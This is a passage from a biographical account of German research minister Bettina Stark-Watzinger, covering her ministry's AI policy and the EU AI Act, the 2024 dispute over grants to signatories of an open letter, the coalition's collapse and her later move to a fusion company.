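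The day after the coalition collapsed, the KI Bundesverband (2024) warned against a standstill in digital policy. The coalition never produced its update of the AI strategy, and the ministry's planned law to give researchers easier access to data did not reach a vote. Jülich's JUPITER supercomputer, which the ministry had expected to start up in late 2024, opened in September 2025. By then the new government under Friedrich Merz had moved education to another ministry and adopted a wider technology programme with AI as one of its priorities. Many of the projects and research centres continued, but the Action Plan no longer guided AI policy.

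### The EU AI Act and the risks of AI

The EU was negotiating its AI Act while the ministry was writing the plan. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk ones such as sorting job applicants, and places few requirements on most others. In the plan, the BMBF welcomed this approach but warned that technically impossible requirements would amount to bans. It wanted the EU to regulate the use of AI, not research on it, and supported the European Parliament's proposal to exempt scientific research.

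Stark-Watzinger's own fullest remarks came at an AI workshop in Brussels in January 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act. According to the FDP's report *EU in die KI-Spitzenposition bringen* (2024), she said that the dangers of AI as a "booster" for fake news, surveillance and cybercrime were real and needed careful management. She called the Act an important success for transparency, safety and reliability, but said that Europe's vision for AI must go beyond rules and that researchers needed freedom from unnecessary constraints. She wanted Europe to build "the best AI" and to make it the safest. The dangers she named come from people misusing AI. She dismissed talk of a danger to humanity as an extreme position and did not otherwise discuss whether AI systems might escape human control.

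At the November meeting, Petra Sitte of the Left objected that the research exemption might leave other scientists unable to check results produced with opaque models, and that companies could avoid the rules by running joint projects with universities. Brandenburg answered that the ministry was funding work on explainable AI and would wait for the final text. The final Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a company cannot sell a product under the exemption just because a university helped to develop it. The exemption does not help other scientists check the results.

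The hardest dispute was over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Germany, France and Italy wanted the developers of such models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Brandenburg told the committee that the ministry fully agreed. He also opposed judging models by size, arguing that what counts as large changes faster than the law. Neither Stark-Watzinger's foreword nor the published accounts of her November and January remarks address this question. The economy and justice ministries led the negotiations for Germany, and the FDP's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued publicly for lighter rules. Brandenburg was speaking for the ministry she headed, but neither his statements nor those of other ministries establish her personal view.

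The ministry got its research exemption but lost on general-purpose models, whose developers have binding duties under the Act. The duties are stricter for the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Commission can adjust the computing threshold, which partly answers Brandenburg's objection. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

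## The 2024 grant dispute and her departure from office

On the morning of 7 May 2024, 60 to 80 people set up a pro-Palestinian protest camp in a courtyard of Freie Universität Berlin. According to Freie Universität Berlin (2024), participants forced their way into lecture halls, set off more than forty fire alarms and refused to negotiate. The university also reported antisemitic sentiments at the protest. It ordered an evacuation at about 11 a.m., and the police cleared the camp at about 3 p.m.

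The next day, lecturers at Berlin universities published an open letter against the police operation. Almost 400 people signed it at first, and more than 1,000 eventually did. In the English version, theleftberlin's *Statement from Teachers at Berlin Universities* (2024), they defended the students' right to peaceful protest, including occupying university grounds, whether or not they agreed with the protesters' demands. They accused the university's leadership of clearing the camp without first seeking dialogue, and asked Berlin's universities not to call the police on their own students or take further legal action against them. They mentioned the situation in Gaza, but not the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, antisemitism or the damage to the buildings.

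Stark-Watzinger approved a statement for the tabloid *Bild* the same afternoon. She said that the letter left her stunned, and that it portrayed the occupiers as victims and played down violence instead of opposing hatred of Israel and Jews. She added that lecturers in particular had to "stand on the ground of the Basic Law", Germany's constitution. She did not explicitly accuse the signatories of opposing the constitution, but she seems to have implied it.

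*Bild* then attacked the signatories in an article headlined "Die UniversiTäter", a pun on the German word for culprits. TU Berlin (2024), another Berlin university, condemned the coverage as defamation and complained to the press council. Freie Universität's leadership, which had called the police, also condemned it. Both were criticising *Bild*, and Stark-Watzinger had given her statement for an earlier article.

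### The emails and Döring's removal

On 11 June *Panorama*, a programme by the public broadcaster NDR, published internal emails from the research ministry showing that officials were asked on 13 May to examine whether the letter was relevant under criminal law. *Jungle World* reported that the same request was also for an assessment under funding law, with "revocation of funding" as a possible consequence.

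Sabine Döring, a philosophy professor and the state secretary responsible for universities, wrote to the ministry's staff on 14 June that she had ordered a legal review and had apparently expressed herself misleadingly. Two days later Stark-Watzinger announced that she had asked Chancellor Scholz to put Döring into temporary retirement, which German law allows for the most senior officials at any time. Stark-Watzinger said the ministry had created the impression that it was considering funding consequences for a letter protected by free speech, and that this contradicted the principles of academic freedom.

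The ministry gave its fullest account in July, in reply to 100 questions from the CDU/CSU, which the Bundestag published as Deutscher Bundestag's *100 Fragen zur Sachverhaltsaufklärung von Bundesministerin Bettina Stark-Watzinger zur sogenannten Fördermittel-Affäre* (2024). It described several separate requests:

| Date | Request | Who made it, according to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Wording for press questions about the letter and about signatories with ministry grants | Press office |
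| 10 May | Overview of which signatories the ministry funded | Head of the universities department |
| 13 May | Broad legal review, which the department took to include funding consequences | Döring, by telephone |
| 17 May | Legal assessment of the letter's content, without funding consequences | Suggested by Döring, with the minister's knowledge |

### The minister's case

Stark-Watzinger said that she had neither ordered nor wanted an examination of funding consequences, and that she first learned of it from the *Panorama* report. The department had put the examination on hold within hours, on the afternoon of 13 May, because the head of the department had doubts. Nobody lost a grant. She did know about a legal assessment, which had found from the beginning that the letter was within the limits of free speech. She refused calls from the CDU/CSU and many academics to resign.

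She did not withdraw her criticism of the letter. Duitsland Instituut reported that she objected to the signatories passing over Hamas's crimes. Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 81. Sitzung* (2024) records her telling a special meeting of the education committee on 10 September that Jewish students no longer dared to go to their universities and that the protests had clearly crossed lines. The heads of memorial sites to the victims of Nazism shared her concern about the occupations. In GHWK's *University occupations and Israel-related antisemitism*, they criticised protesters who would continue talks with university leaders only if those leaders first recognised an Israeli genocide.

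At the same meeting, she said academic freedom was extremely valuable and had to be defended "in every direction". She said her ministry awarded grants for scientific excellence, "not according to political worldview".

### The critics' case

More than 2,000 academics signed a second open letter calling for her resignation. They argued that withdrawing people's grants because of their political statements would violate the constitution, and that even examining such sanctions internally intimidated researchers. Many also objected to how she had spoken about colleagues who had defended a right. Kienscherf, one of the original signatories, told Courthouse News that the distinction between the right to protest and the goals of a protest had been lost in the public debate.

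In *Warum die FDP-Wissenschaftsministerin unhaltbar ist*, published in Blog der Republik, Lothar Zechlin, a legal scholar and former university rector, called the check a test of people's convictions. He held the minister responsible for it no matter who ordered it.

The CDU/CSU pressed her hardest in parliament even though it firmly rejected the original letter, so not all the criticism came from sympathy with the protesters. Her coalition partners were also uneasy. Oliver Kaczmarek of the SPD told the committee that the ministry's decisions about what to disclose had increased the political damage.

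### Who asked for the check

The head of the universities department made the written request to examine funding consequences. The ministry said he was carrying out Döring's telephone order as he had understood it. The CDU/CSU complained that neither of them had recorded the order in writing, so the best evidence for the ministry's version is Döring's own email of 14 June.

That evidence became much weaker in September. On the 9th, Döring said she had only ever dealt with whether the letter challenged the state's monopoly on force and whether political activists could also restrict academic freedom. She ruled out having caused a misunderstanding. Days later, the press published chats from the messenger Wire about how her email came about. The CDU/CSU quoted them in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Weitere Sachverhaltsaufklärung von der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung Bettina Stark-Watzinger*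 (2024).

According to these chats, the ministry's head of communications sent Döring a draft email on the evening of 13 June. During editing, the review that Döring said she had intended changed from "constitutional" to "legal". This made the supposed misunderstanding more plausible, since a legal review could include funding law. The next morning Stark-Watzinger told Döring to send the email by 11 a.m. and only in the agreed version. The ministry did not deny that the chats were genuine, but called them personal communication and declined to discuss them.

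At 11.41 on 10 May, three days before Döring's call, the department head asked which signatories the ministry funded directly or indirectly. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU told the committee that the responsible unit replied by email on 12 May, advising against including conclusions under funding law. If he summarised that email correctly, at least some officials were already thinking about funding consequences before Döring gave her order.

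Stark-Watzinger answered that the overview was normal preparation for questions from journalists and had nothing to do with the later check. But the ministry had changed its account. In June it told the magazine *Cicero* that the press office had worked on such a list on its own initiative. In July it said the press office had neither requested nor received the list.

Work on the names continued after the afternoon of 13 May, when the ministry said it had put the check on hold. On 14 May, someone at the agency that administered the grants wrote that marking names in lists had caused great discomfort among colleagues. The unit received the list on 15 May. *The list gets longer* (2024), an article critical of the ministry, put the number of current grant holders at 15 and reported that the released emails showed no sign of a withdrawal. The ministry said the list belonged to the request of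 10 May. This is possible, since names were requested then, but the ministry had blacked out the senders and recipients, which made its account difficult for outsiders to check.

### Döring's lawsuit

On 4 July Döring applied to the administrative court in Minden for an urgent order that would stop the ministry from repeating its statement of 16 June and allow her to answer questions from CDU/CSU members of parliament. Former officials remain bound by confidentiality, and Stark-Watzinger had refused to release her from it.

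The Minden Administrative Court rejected both requests on 6 September (Verwaltungsgericht Minden, *Eilantrag der ehemaligen Staatssekretärin in der „Fördergeldaffäre“ abgelehnt*, 2024). It found that the ministry had not accused Döring of asking for an examination of funding consequences, but had only said that she gave the underlying order and later described it as unclear, both of which were true. The judges accepted that the public had an interest in learning what had happened, but held that Döring could assert only her own rights, which the ministry had not violated.

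After the ruling, the ministry said that the court had fully adopted its view, while Döring said that even the court now understood the ministry's statement to mean that she had not asked for the funding check. Döring had the better reading on that point, although she lost the case. The judges had also relied on her email of 14 June, which they attributed to her because it came from her account. The chats about its drafting became public only after the ruling. Her appeal to the higher administrative court in Münster was still pending on 7 November 2024. By then the ministry had spent about €51,000 on lawyers for the dispute.

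### What the minister knew

None of the published documents shows that Stark-Watzinger ordered the examination of funding consequences or knew about it before 11 June. *The list gets longer* nevertheless concluded from the emails that she had been informed, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* wrote that the chats cast doubt on her account.

The files could hardly have settled the matter, though, because the minister briefed by telephone with her state secretaries and senior staff on working days, and nobody took minutes. When asked how often she had spoken to Döring and the department head about the letter, the ministry replied that it had no duty to record every conversation.

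She also passed up chances to clear up the doubts. She could have let Döring speak, but argued that a court, unlike a parliamentary committee, was a neutral place for this. When SPD members asked to see the unredacted emails in the Bundestag's secure reading room, the ministry said they already had everything relevant. She was within her rights, because this was an ordinary committee and only a committee of inquiry can compel testimony. Her account may well be true, but she asked parliament to take much of it on trust.

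### Whether a check without sanctions restricts academic freedom

Ria Schröder of the FDP told the committee that the affair amounted to a false impression that lasted a few hours, and that nobody had withdrawn money or prepared to do so. Her colleague Stephan Seiter said that a ministry had to be able to examine whether universities were upholding the law. The Minden court, interpreting the ministry's statement, also found that compiling names is not yet an examination of funding consequences. It did not decide whether such lists restrict academic freedom.

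Kaczmarek asked what the ministry would have done if its lawyers had found something wrong with the letter. The signatories worked for the states, so the federal government could not discipline them, and he asked what consequences were left other than the loss of grants. Stark-Watzinger did not answer directly. She said that the check was a misunderstanding and that such things did not happen in her ministry.

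Intimidation is a serious concern in German constitutional law even without a formal penalty. In its 1983 census ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court warned that people who expect the authorities to record their participation in an assembly may decide not to exercise their rights. The check in this case was secret at first, but it could deter people once the signatories learned of it about four weeks later.

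According to *Der Spiegel*, Roland Philippi, who later succeeded Döring as state secretary, wrote in one of the leaked chats that he would have nothing against it if some "confused figures" did not sign such appeals for fear of losing their funding. He called this his personal opinion. The message makes the academics' fear reasonable, although it does not prove that the ministry wanted to frighten anyone. The academics had the stronger argument on this question, and Stark-Watzinger had conceded much of it on 16 June, when she said that even the impression of such a check could damage researchers' trust.

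### The end of the coalition

Stark-Watzinger left office because the coalition broke up over the budget, not because of the grant dispute. Scholz wanted to suspend the debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing, to pay for further support for Ukraine. Christian Lindner, the finance minister and FDP leader, refused and proposed an early election. Scholz dismissed him on the evening of 6 November 2024.

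Lindner said that agreeing would have violated his oath of office and that Scholz had planned the break. Scholz accused Lindner of putting his party before the country and repeatedly breaking his trust. Both sides had prepared for a split. Scholz had a written speech ready that evening, and the FDP later published an internal paper, drafted before the break, on how the party could leave the government.

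The FDP withdrew its other ministers, and Stark-Watzinger and Marco Buschmann received their dismissal certificates from the federal president on 7 November. Volker Wissing left the party and stayed in the cabinet. Cem Özdemir of the Greens, the agriculture minister, also took over the research ministry.

Stark-Watzinger left behind the unfinished bills on academic contracts and research data, the transfer agency and the overdue update of the AI strategy. She also had not finished talks with the states about a second round of federal money for digital equipment in schools. Özdemir reached an agreement with them in December. He also took over the grant dispute and presented a report on the internal check to the education committee on 29 January 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 92. Sitzung* (2025).

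In the election of 23 February 2025 the FDP won 4.3% of the vote and lost all its seats in the Bundestag, including hers. Thorsten Lieb, one of her deputies in Hesse, succeeded her as state chair in April. Her time as deputy federal leader ended in May, when a party congress elected a new leadership under Christian Dürr.

### Focused Energy

In May 2026 Stark-Watzinger joined Focused Energy, a German-American company that is developing laser fusion and grew out of research at the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Hesse. She began as senior strategic adviser on global energy and innovation policy and later became chief corporate affairs officer, a management post that covers relations with governments and the public.

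The company had benefited from public money under her ministry, taking part in PriFUSIO, a ministry-funded project on optical components for fusion lasers. SPRIND, a federal innovation agency that the ministry helped to oversee, also planned to put up to €90 million into a subsidiary to develop laser technology with Focused Energy and its competitor Marvel Fusion. Her new job was therefore in a field that she had helped to fund, which is the kind of conflict that Germany's rules on jobs after office are meant to prevent. The funding does not show that she favoured the company, since her fusion programme supported a whole industry.

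Under those rules, former ministers must notify the federal government of any job outside the public service that they intend to start within 18 months of leaving office. The government can prohibit the job for up to a year, or for the full 18 months in serious cases. For Stark-Watzinger, the period ended on 7 May 2026, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported her new job on 15 May. If she started after the 7th, she did not need to notify the government, and it could no longer have stopped her. The timing suggests she waited for the period to end.
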